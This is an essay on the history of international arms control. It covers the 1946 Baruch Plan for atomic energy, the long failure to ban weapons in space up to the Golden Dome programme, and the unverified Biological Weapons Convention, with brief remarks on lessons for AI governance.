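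In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a government power company, finished a plan for international control of atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls it the most detailed American proposal of the period.

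The consultants thought that inspections alone could not stop a government from diverting a civil programme to weapons, so they divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material, and only it could do research on weapons. Governments and companies could carry on with safe activities, such as ordinary research and running power stations, but the Authority would license and inspect them.

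International ownership of enrichment plants would have made inspectors' work much easier. Any such plant in national hands would have broken the rules, so inspectors would not have had to judge what a government meant to do with it. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

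But the division depended on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which would leave it useful for power but not for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, criticised the idea as soon as the report became public, and it has not proved workable since. If a country could use its reactor fuel for bombs, the power stations that the plan left under national control were dangerous too.

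### What Baruch changed

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it before presenting it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a very different proposal.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
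|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them | States keep them |
| Plants that can make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them but may not make weapons |
| Order of steps | States disclose and hand over facilities in stages; American bombs come last | A survey of Soviet resources comes first; American bombs come last | States destroy all bombs within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
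| Penalties | No automatic punishment | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violations under its own law |
| Security Council veto | No special rule | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which was probably a mistake. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, both pointed out that the veto would make little difference. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could respond as they liked, including with war, whatever the Security Council decided.

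The order of steps mattered more. Wallace argued that the Soviet Union had little to bargain with except American ignorance of how far its research had got and how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. A survey could also have shown American bombers where to strike, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive war. Gromyko's order had the opposite fault, because the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

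In January 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs, though its own war planners assumed it had 196. An exchange of information could have revealed to Stalin how small the arsenal was.

In late December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action, so the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

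### Would Stalin have accepted a better offer?

Historians disagree about how far Baruch was to blame. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe side with those who think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing any one of them would not have prevented it.

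There is good evidence that Stalin would have rejected international control of atomic energy. He was fully committed to building a bomb by the end of August 1945, long before Baruch changed the American proposal for international control, and thought he could catch up or make do with larger conventional forces. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

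Stalin's bomb programme is the weakest part of this evidence, because any government would want a bomb if it expected its rival to keep one. His decision to build one does not show what he would have done if offered a fair way for both to stop. His hostility to inspectors is stronger evidence, because every workable plan needed them. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

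The United States also had reasons to refuse. It had demobilised most of its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many officials also doubted Soviet technical ability and expected the American monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A less provocative version of the American plan would therefore probably have failed too. Each government thought it could manage an arms race, and since only one of them had the bomb, any order of steps toward international control would have left one side exposed for a time. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have changed the outcome, such as rough military equality between the two countries or much less conflict over Europe and Asia. The Soviet position also depended heavily on Stalin, and the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that his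 successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

### What governments agreed later

The UN created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, with much weaker powers than the Authority of the 1946 plans. The first test ban followed in 1963 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, by which time Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civil nuclear material. The five countries that already had the bomb could keep it but promised to negotiate on disarmament, which avoided the old quarrel over who should disarm first.

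The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves reactors and enrichment plants in national hands, which Oppenheimer's group had thought too dangerous. This has worked better than they feared. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. An early failure to reach agreement need not be permanent, although the treaty was much narrower than the original plan and came too late to prevent the arms race. The combined American and Soviet stockpiles had grown from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

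Aviation followed a similar course on a smaller scale, with governments accepting a limit on how they could use aircraft but never one on owning them. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set common rules for civil flying but left airlines under national control. In 1977 a protocol to the Geneva Conventions banned attacks meant mainly to terrorise civilians, more than fifty years after jurists at The Hague had drafted a similar rule for bombing.

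### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

The most hopeful lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw for other powerful technologies is that governments may seriously consider radical proposals, and even adopt them as official policy, when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. In the aviation talks of the 1930s, for example, France and Britain both put forward plans that would have seemed absurd twenty years earlier. But official adoption is weak evidence that a government wants a deal. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control of atomic energy, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

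Another lesson is that a plan may need the support of realists, people who judge foreign policy mainly by national power. Baruch's appointment only partly supports this. It made the plan more acceptable in Congress, but Baruch then changed the plan in ways that made it less acceptable in Moscow. Gaining support at home does little good if it leads to changes that give the other side even more reason to reject the plan.

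Zaidi and Dafoe also find that technical experts can shape policy but risk looking politically naive. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had great influence, but one of their worst mistakes was a technical one. They relied on denaturing, which was speculative even then. Zaidi and Dafoe give plenty of evidence that policymaking was muddled, but by their own account clearer thinking would probably not have produced an agreement.

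They wrote with AI in mind and list several ways it differs from nuclear technology. Private companies do most of the work on AI, for example, and it already had widespread civil uses when they wrote, whereas nobody had built a nuclear power station by 1946. They also note that extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. Some differences favour an agreement on AI, since they judged in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less opposed than in 1946. But the negotiators of 1946 failed to agree even though they had just lived through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

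## Why are most weapons in space still not banned?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit, so a country can launch a satellite armed with a laser or an explosive charge without breaking it. The treaty also allows ballistic missiles, even those with nuclear warheads, to cross space on the way to their targets, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes. It does not cover a nuclear-armed anti-satellite (ASAT) interceptor that climbs straight to its target without entering orbit, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

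The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 filled part of this gap by prohibiting the two superpowers from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences. The idea was that if neither side could defend itself against a nuclear attack, neither would need to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defences. The treaty covered an anti-satellite weapon only if it could also shoot down long-range missiles.

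The United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying the treaty's limits stopped it from protecting itself against terrorism and missiles from other countries. It left in June 2002 (Reitmann, 2025, *The History of PAROS* [prevention of an arms race in outer space]). Since then, no arms control treaty has kept conventional weapons out of orbit.

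### The anti-satellite talks of 1978–79

The United States carried out the first test of an anti-satellite weapon in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of its target. It later kept nuclear-armed interceptors on two Pacific islands and formally retired the last of them in 1975. The Soviet weapon, first tested in 1968, went into orbit, approached its target and exploded. By the late 1970s American officials regarded it as operational, while a newer and potentially better American weapon had not yet flown.

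According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, American officials ordered a study before the talks of whether to accept a treaty that left the Soviet Union ahead or let both countries keep testing until they were more equal. A permanent test ban might have left the United States with a weapon it had never tested.

President Carter proposed negotiations in March 1977, and US and Soviet delegations held three rounds of talks between June 1978 and June 1979. By May 1979 they were working on a joint draft. Both sides accepted a ban on damaging or destroying each other's satellites or changing their orbits, but the Soviet Union wanted an exception for satellites used for "hostile acts".

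The head of the American delegation, Robert Buchheim, reported one argument over this exception in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1979). His Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, said that a country might have only minutes or hours to stop a hostile satellite, but withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months. Buchheim replied that the United States would see such a threat coming. He found it hard to take seriously "a monster which could devour the whole city of Cleveland with one bite". He wanted the two sides to consult if a problem arose, and to amend or leave the agreement if they could not solve the problem.

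Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador two weeks later that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Vance was right, because each side could have decided for itself what counted as hostile. But the American position also had a gap. Buchheim said the agreement should not cover the many other ways to stop a satellite from working, and he declined to give examples when Khlestov asked. A ban on blowing up satellites but not on jamming them would have favored whichever side was better at jamming.

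The Soviet Union also insisted that any agreement cover the American space shuttle, as the State Department's *Preface* to its published records of the talks explains. NASA had designed the shuttle to retrieve satellites from orbit, so it might also have been able to capture another country's satellites. The Soviet Union was secretly developing its own shuttle at the time, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space*.

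The talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. Soon afterwards, Hafner judged in *Anti-satellite weapons* that the talks had made important progress and that the prospects remained good, partly because neither side had advanced its weapons much since. But the weapons later advanced, and in September 1985 a missile launched from an American fighter aircraft destroyed a satellite.

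### Deadlock in Geneva

In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against stationing any weapons in space. According to a White House memo, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon* (Stearman, 1981), American officials suspected that the recent first flight of the shuttle *Columbia* had prompted the proposal. The draft would have banned missile defences in orbit, which the United States was considering. It would have let both countries keep their existing anti-satellite weapons, which they launched from the ground or from aircraft. That year, Western governments asked the Conference on Disarmament to concentrate instead on anti-satellite weapons, in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

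A second Soviet draft, in 1983, went much further and would have required both countries to destroy their anti-satellite weapons and stop testing new ones. But it did not define an anti-satellite system. It would also have banned military uses of crewed spacecraft, and the United States planned to launch spy satellites from the shuttle, including those it used to check Soviet compliance with other treaties.

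The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. In a March 1984 report to Congress, it argued that compliance would be hard to verify and that the United States needed its own anti-satellite weapon because Soviet satellites could find targets for Soviet forces. Better inspections might have addressed the first objection but not the second.

After three years of argument over whether a committee on space weapons should be able to negotiate, the Conference on Disarmament set one up in 1985 that could only hold discussions. The United States opposed a negotiating mandate and preferred to deal with the Soviet Union directly, according to NTI's *PAROS Treaty*. In 1990 the United States told the Conference that it had found no practical measures for space that suited multilateral talks. Some other Western governments argued that there was no arms race in space and that existing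 law was enough. The committee last met in 1994. The Conference works by consensus, so reviving the committee required every member to accept a wider programme of work, and not all did.

### The Russian and Chinese draft treaty

Russia and China outlined a new treaty in 2002, citing the collapse of the ABM Treaty. They submitted a full draft in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Parties would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against each other's satellites.

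The revised *Draft Treaty on the Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (2014) defines a weapon in space as any object there, or part of one, "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects. The definition therefore depends on the builder's intent. A company might build a satellite with a robotic arm to remove debris, but the same arm could bend another satellite's antenna or push that satellite out of orbit. Even an ordinary communications satellite can destroy another by crashing into it. Under the draft, neither satellite would be a weapon unless someone had built or altered it to do such harm.

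An outside observer cannot easily tell these purposes apart. Inspectors could examine a satellite before launch and find only an arm, a camera and some thrusters, all of which a repair satellite needs. For this kind of reason, Vaynman and Volpe rated space technology from 1970 onward as low in distinguishability. Armed forces, especially in China and the United States, also increasingly use commercial satellites, which makes military and civilian purposes even harder to distinguish.

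A definition broad enough to cover everything that could harm a satellite would ban much of the civilian space industry. Countries can also do a lot of damage without any weapon in space. In February 2022, a Russian cyberattack on the KA-SAT satellite network cut off tens of thousands of people in Europe from the internet and interrupted control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, as Reitmann describes.

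Critics objected just as strongly to the draft's treatment of ground-based missiles. The draft counts a device as "placed in outer space" only if it orbits the Earth at least once, follows part of such an orbit before leaving it, or stays in space permanently. A missile that flies straight up to a satellite does none of these. China, Russia, India and the United States have all destroyed satellites with such missiles. Russia and China replied that the ban on using force would cover a missile attack launched from anywhere. It would, but a country could still build the missiles and keep them ready. It could apparently also test them on its own satellites, because the draft defines the use of force as an action meant to damage another state's property.

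In September 2014, the United States objected that the draft treaty lacked verification and did not ban possessing, testing or stockpiling weapons that a country could later put into space (Gandenberger, 2014, *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting*). The draft said only that verification "may form the subject of an additional protocol". EU members and others had similar doubts. In slides defending the draft, Liu argued that a treaty does not need verification, citing the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as examples. The Biological Weapons Convention was a poor example because the Soviet Union had secretly violated it.

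These objections were sound, but they do not fully explain why the United States refused to negotiate. It could have proposed amendments to cover ground-based missiles, as Western governments had wanted in 1981. Reitmann also points out that one class of space weapon, interceptors based in orbit to shoot down missiles, would be fairly easy to recognise. Since the early 1980s, the Soviet Union and then Russia had most wanted to ban these interceptors, because they feared that a good enough defence would make their nuclear weapons useless. The United States wanted to keep the option of building such interceptors.

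American officials were also wary of appearing to accept the draft as a starting point. In 2019, a UN group of experts nearly agreed on a report about elements of a treaty, but the United States objected that the text looked too much like a treaty itself. Another group agreed on a report in 2024, with the caveat that its members did not support every part.

### A code of conduct

In December 2008, the European Union proposed a less ambitious approach: a voluntary code under which countries would notify each other of risky manoeuvres, limit debris and avoid damaging space objects unless they had a good justification. Such a code didn't need inspections or an agreed definition of a weapon.

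The EU's draft code of conduct for space activities failed. In early 2012 the Obama administration said it would not sign the draft, though it kept helping to revise it. Senators had argued that any restriction on what the armed forces could do in space would harm national security. Russia and China objected that the EU was running the talks outside the UN. Some other governments complained that the EU had consulted them too late, and others would accept only a binding treaty. The EU held its last consultations in 2015.

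The failure of the code is good evidence that technical problems were only part of the difficulty. Some American senators disliked any limit, while Russia and China disliked the forum and had their own draft to promote. The EU could have consulted earlier, but it probably could not have overcome these other obstacles.

### Banning a test instead of a weapon

In January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The satellite was more than 800 kilometres up, where debris can stay in orbit for decades. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites at a lower altitude, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces. Months later these pieces were still causing tens of thousands of close approaches to other satellites.

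In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air, and asked other countries to do the same. The pledge avoids the problem of defining a space weapon, because nobody has to work out what a satellite is for or what its owner intends. Other countries can detect the launch, watch the target break up and count the pieces by radar, without sending inspectors. The pledge does not cover deliberate collisions between satellites, which would be harder to tell from accidents.

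In December 2022 the General Assembly called on all countries to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Of the other three countries that have tested such missiles, Russia and China voted against and India abstained. By 2025, 38 countries had made the pledge. Most of them had no tests to give up, though France and Japan could probably build such missiles. Russia, China and India had not joined.

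The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had last destroyed a satellite in 2008 and was already confident that its missiles worked. In the 1978–79 talks, by contrast, it had worried that a test ban would leave it behind. The pledge does not limit possession or wartime use, so it has some of the same gaps that American officials criticised in the Russian and Chinese draft.

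Countries can also develop anti-satellite missiles without hitting anything. The American test of 1959 was a near miss, and a modern missile can aim at an empty point in space. A ban on destructive tests therefore protects satellites from debris much better than it prevents an arms race. Debris alone justifies the ban, since it threatens every country's satellites, including those of the country that made it.

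The main proposals cover quite different things:

| Proposal | Weapons in orbit | Anti-satellite missiles on the ground | Attacks on other countries' satellites | Destructive tests on a country's own satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet draft, 1981 | Bans them | Allows them | Bans them, unless the satellite carries weapons | Allows them from the ground |
| Soviet draft, 1983 | Bans them | Bans them and requires their destruction | Bans them | Bans them |
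| Russian and Chinese draft, 2014 | Bans them | Allows possession | Bans them, subject to the right of self-defence | Appears to allow them from the ground |
| European code, 2014 version | Sets no specific limit | Sets no specific limit | Discourages them, with exceptions | Discourages them, with exceptions |
| American pledge, 2022 | Sets no limit | Allows possession | Sets no limit | Rules out tests with missiles launched from Earth |

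### The Security Council votes of 2024

In February 2024, American officials said they believed Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit and use against satellites. Russia denied it. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites across a wide area, and placing the weapon there would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

In April the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit and to call on countries not to develop them for that use. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution, objecting that it left out all other weapons. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to include them, but it did not get enough votes.

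Russia submitted its own resolution in May, calling for a ban on all weapons in space. Seven members voted for it, two short of the nine it needed, while seven voted against and one abstained. The American delegate called the resolution a diversion and said that Russia had launched a satellite days earlier that was probably a weapon.

Russia had a fair point that the American resolution left out weapons the United States might want. But this was a weak reason to veto it, since it restated an obligation Russia already had, and Russia could have voted for it and still pressed for a wider ban.

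### The UN working group and Golden Dome

The General Assembly had by then set up two rival working groups, one on norms of behaviour and one on a treaty. It merged them in December 2024 and asked the new group to recommend measures by 2028. The first session, in April 2025, stalled over the agenda. Russia wanted the group to consider only a binding treaty, and it objected to non-governmental organisations taking part. In July 2025 the members agreed to discuss binding and voluntary measures on separate tracks. They held their third session on 6–10 July 2026, according to the Philippine space agency (PhilSA, 2026). The group works by consensus, and Reitmann found that governments doubted in 2025 that it would agree on a final report.

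The United States has returned to the idea of missile defences in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defence against every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. Its most disputed part is a fleet of satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while their engines were still burning (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026).

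A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and interceptors in low orbit move constantly, so most of them would be too far from any given launch to reach the missile in time. The United States could therefore need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

The programme's current aims are narrower than the president's order. In September 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, said it was prioritising defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing defences, and a second would add new technologies by 2035. Guetlein put the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a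 system able to carry out the full order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

A small system would threaten Russia's nuclear deterrent much less than a large one. But Russian and Chinese planners cannot be sure it would stay small, and no treaty now limits its size.

The United States has not yet committed to building the interceptors. By August 2026, twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that passes the next round, which requires flying an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Larger production contracts would follow only if Guetlein's office judged the system feasible. In principle, this leaves time to negotiate a limit before the United States has a working fleet to protect. But the flight tests, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited, are due to start in 2027, a year before the UN group is supposed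 to finish.

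## Why does the ban on biological weapons have no inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify. A laboratory can therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. Because the rule names no organisms, it also covers those discovered or made since 1972, which has kept the ban from going out of date. But it makes inspection difficult, since finding a dangerous organism does not prove a violation unless the inspector also knows what it is for.

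### A weapon that seemed to matter little

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969, while talks covering both biological and chemical weapons were stalled, partly over verification. That November President Nixon renounced American biological weapons without asking for anything in return. His officials saw little military use for them in a country that had nuclear weapons. The United States had already given them up, so it lost nothing more by signing a treaty without inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the reward for cheating looked small, so the ban seemed to need little monitoring.

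The Soviet government valued biological weapons more highly. It joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the weapons programme had existed.

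The treaty relied on its parties to police each other (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). A state with suspicions could ask for consultations or take its evidence to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the parties also agreed to exchange information every year on subjects such as high-containment laboratories. By early December 2025, a record 117 states had reported for that year, but nobody checks what they report.

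### Why biology is hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material that enters and leaves a plant and ask about any that is missing. Guthrie (2025) points out that this method works badly for living organisms, which reproduce and die. Ward adds that a small quantity of a biological agent can matter militarily, and that almost all the equipment has civil uses and is available nearly everywhere. A government would not need a stockpile, because it could take over ordinary production plants once it decided to use the weapons.

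The lack of a stockpile is the most serious of these difficulties because the last step might take only days, leaving other states little time to respond. Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in their "dead zone" of technologies that are too risky to inspect closely.

### The road to a protocol

At a review conference in 1991, the United States blocked proposals to negotiate on verification, arguing that no international body could verify compliance. It agreed only to a study, known as VEREX, by government scientists. They examined 21 possible measures and reported in September 1993 that some would strengthen the treaty. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, calls the results vague and inconclusive. The Clinton administration shared the earlier doubts about verification but thought more openness could still deter violations. In 1994 the parties set up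 the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a binding protocol, and talks began in 1995 under the consensus rule.

The group's mandate combined aims that were hard to reconcile. Western governments wanted measures to check compliance, Russia insisted on definitions of the treaty's terms, and developing countries wanted more of the trade and scientific cooperation that Article X of the BWC promises. By 2001 the draft was 343 pages long and had disputed passages in square brackets throughout. On 30 March that year the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a shorter compromise text.

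### Declarations, visits and investigations

Under Tóth's text, each government would first declare the facilities that would be most useful for making biological weapons. It could leave out confidential information, and the text exempted many defence facilities and most drug plants.

A new international organisation would then send inspectors to some of the declared sites, chosen at random. The host government would control what the inspectors saw on these "transparency visits", and they could not take samples. They would judge whether a plant's capabilities fitted its stated purpose. A plant with far more capacity than its products required, for example, would raise questions. If a declaration seemed wrong or seemed to omit a site, the organisation could seek an explanation and make a "clarification visit".

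As a last resort, a state that suspected another of a violation could request a challenge investigation. Investigators might visit a suspect facility or examine an alleged attack or an unusual outbreak of disease.

The visits were meant to discourage governments from using commercial plants as cover, not to find a weapon. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction*, a defence of the protocol written shortly before the American refusal, explains the reasoning with an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A government with a secret programme would ideally hide it in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would probably move the work to a secret site, which would cost more and where any sign of activity would be suspicious in itself.

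Other governments, mostly American allies, reported twelve trial visits during the negotiations. Half involved more than one country or had foreign observers. According to Rosenberg, the conclusion from all twelve was that such visits would increase confidence in compliance and that the hosts could protect confidential information. The United States submitted no official trial reports. The trials are better evidence that hosts can protect secrets than that visits can detect cheating, because the hosts were cooperating and had nothing illegal to hide.

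### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives three main reasons.

Mahley first argued that the protocol would not catch or deter cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they often changed. Chemical plants that could make weapons ingredients were fewer and easier to recognise, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Governments would declare an almost random selection of biological facilities, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared ones. Most visits would also take place in the countries least likely to cheat, because those countries had the most biotechnology. American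 officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers.

The second ground was biodefence, the work of protecting people against biological attack. The United States had the largest declared programme of any country in the talks, so it had the most to lose by revealing what it could and could not defend against. Mahley said the exemptions in the text still did not protect this work enough, yet would let a country that cheated hide weapons work in facilities it did not have to declare. Closing that gap would mean declaring all biodefence work, which Mahley said would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to American security.

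Finally, Mahley argued that inspectors could learn company secrets. A plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment could show how it kept costs down. A company could restrict what inspectors saw, but then a rival firm or government might accuse it of hiding something.

### What the protocol's defenders replied

Rosenberg answered the first objection by saying that nobody had promised to catch every cheat. Mahley had made the same point to Congress in September 2000, saying that the United States had never expected an effectively verifiable treaty and wanted the protocol to make cheating harder. Rosenberg also blamed the United States for much of the text's weakness. American negotiators had insisted on the loopholes for biodefence, opposed declarations by most production plants and helped to keep sampling out of the visits. They had then complained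 that the text missed relevant facilities.

The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't follow that the United States would have supported a stronger text. The loopholes existed to protect secrets. Closing them would have made cheating easier to detect, but it would also have made the protocol even less acceptable to the United States.

The defenders had the better case on company secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined, allowed more intrusive inspections and covered some of the same facilities. American drug companies also underwent regular inspections by the Food and Drug Administration and by countries that bought their products. Mahley had testified in 2000 that the effect on American facilities "should be manageable".

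The drug industry was still worried, above all about its proprietary strains of microbes. But the protocol's text already left out sampling and gave the host control of access in order to meet the industry's main demands. Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's criticism and using it as cover for their own objections. This is an opponent's reading of their motives, though some other evidence fits it. European drug companies, often parts of the same multinationals, had helped their governments develop policies supporting the protocol. By the summer of 2001, the American industry's associations were avoiding a public position on the text. Companies probably helped weaken the protocol, but they do not seem to have caused its final rejection.

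### The objections behind the American refusal

*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a final agreement before Mahley spoke that July. This makes the United States look almost alone, but Ward describes the session that spring very differently.

| State | What it wanted changed in April and May 2001 |
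|---|---|
| Russia | Definitions and threshold quantities; no investigations of suspicious outbreaks |
| China | No investigations of suspicious outbreaks; an end to "discriminatory" export controls |
| Iran | A settlement on export controls, without which there would be no protocol |
| Pakistan | A right to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security |
| India | Binding international rules on exports; compulsory consultations before any investigation |

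Russia's proposals would have done the most damage. Russia wanted investigators to presume that a facility was complying if it held less than a set quantity of each organism, although a small sample is enough to grow a large amount. It also asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon", and a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had helped to expose Iraq's biological programme.

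The dispute over exports divided the delegations along different lines. Western countries belonged to the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to abolish the group and let a panel of experts overrule a government that refused an export. To defend its refusal, that government might have had to reveal its intelligence about the buyer.

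Ward concludes that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Ward may be right, but had represented the United States, which was blamed for the failure. China and some developing countries had also attacked the chairmen's compromise texts at the end of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban talks, yet both sets of talks produced treaties after further concessions. In July 2001 the objectors had still not rejected Tóth's text outright. Because the United States refused first, nobody found out which of their demands they would have dropped.

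The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001. Some delegations wanted to carry on without the United States, but the consensus rule prevented it.

### The working group since 2022

The parties did not return to verification until their 2022 review conference, which set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group had 60 days of meetings over four years to cover seven subjects, including compliance. The conference also asked the group to design two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise international cooperation.

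Russia and Iran have done the most to delay it. In December 2024 Russia stopped a plan for a special conference to create the two bodies early, citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that few others shared. A year later the group was supposed to finish its report, but by the last afternoon it had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft. Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether it was trying to improve the text or to use up the time. Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation agreed with it.

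The group made faster progress in 2026. In February the delegations clearly agreed that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should examine. The United States wanted it to consider only the treaty's first two articles, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Others wanted it to cover the treaty's promises of scientific cooperation as well. The delegations also disagreed about whether all verification measures had to be legally binding.

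By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The figure overstates their progress, because no state is committed to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. The hardest remaining dispute was over export controls and sanctions, much as in 2001. The United States also objected to, among other things, the words "legally-binding" and letting donors such as the European Union pay into a cooperation fund. The tenth and last session, which has to settle the rest, opened on 7 December 2026.

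Even a complete success would not bring inspections. The new group on verification would meet for about 20 days a year, at an estimated cost of $600,000, roughly 30% of the treaty's annual budget. If governments started negotiating a binding agreement now, Guthrie expects a new organisation would still be a decade or more away. Failure could be worse than delay, and Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding".

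### AI as a threat and as an inspector

In 2001 Rosenberg argued that terrorists were very unlikely to carry out a mass attack with biological weapons because they lacked the expertise or resources. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of both and still failed in nine attempts. AI may make such an attack more likely by making expertise easier to get. Opening the December session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). In August the working group's chairman had cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

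The general purpose criterion already bans making such viruses as weapons. But the inspections planned in 2001 would have concentrated on large, declared facilities and done little to find a small group working in secret. The treaty leaves that task to national governments, which must prevent anyone on their territory from making biological weapons.

AI might also help with verification. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) called the announcement unexpected, and it seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification. But the White House published no plan, according to The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed*. American officials discussed the idea with other delegations in Geneva that December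 but left many questions open.

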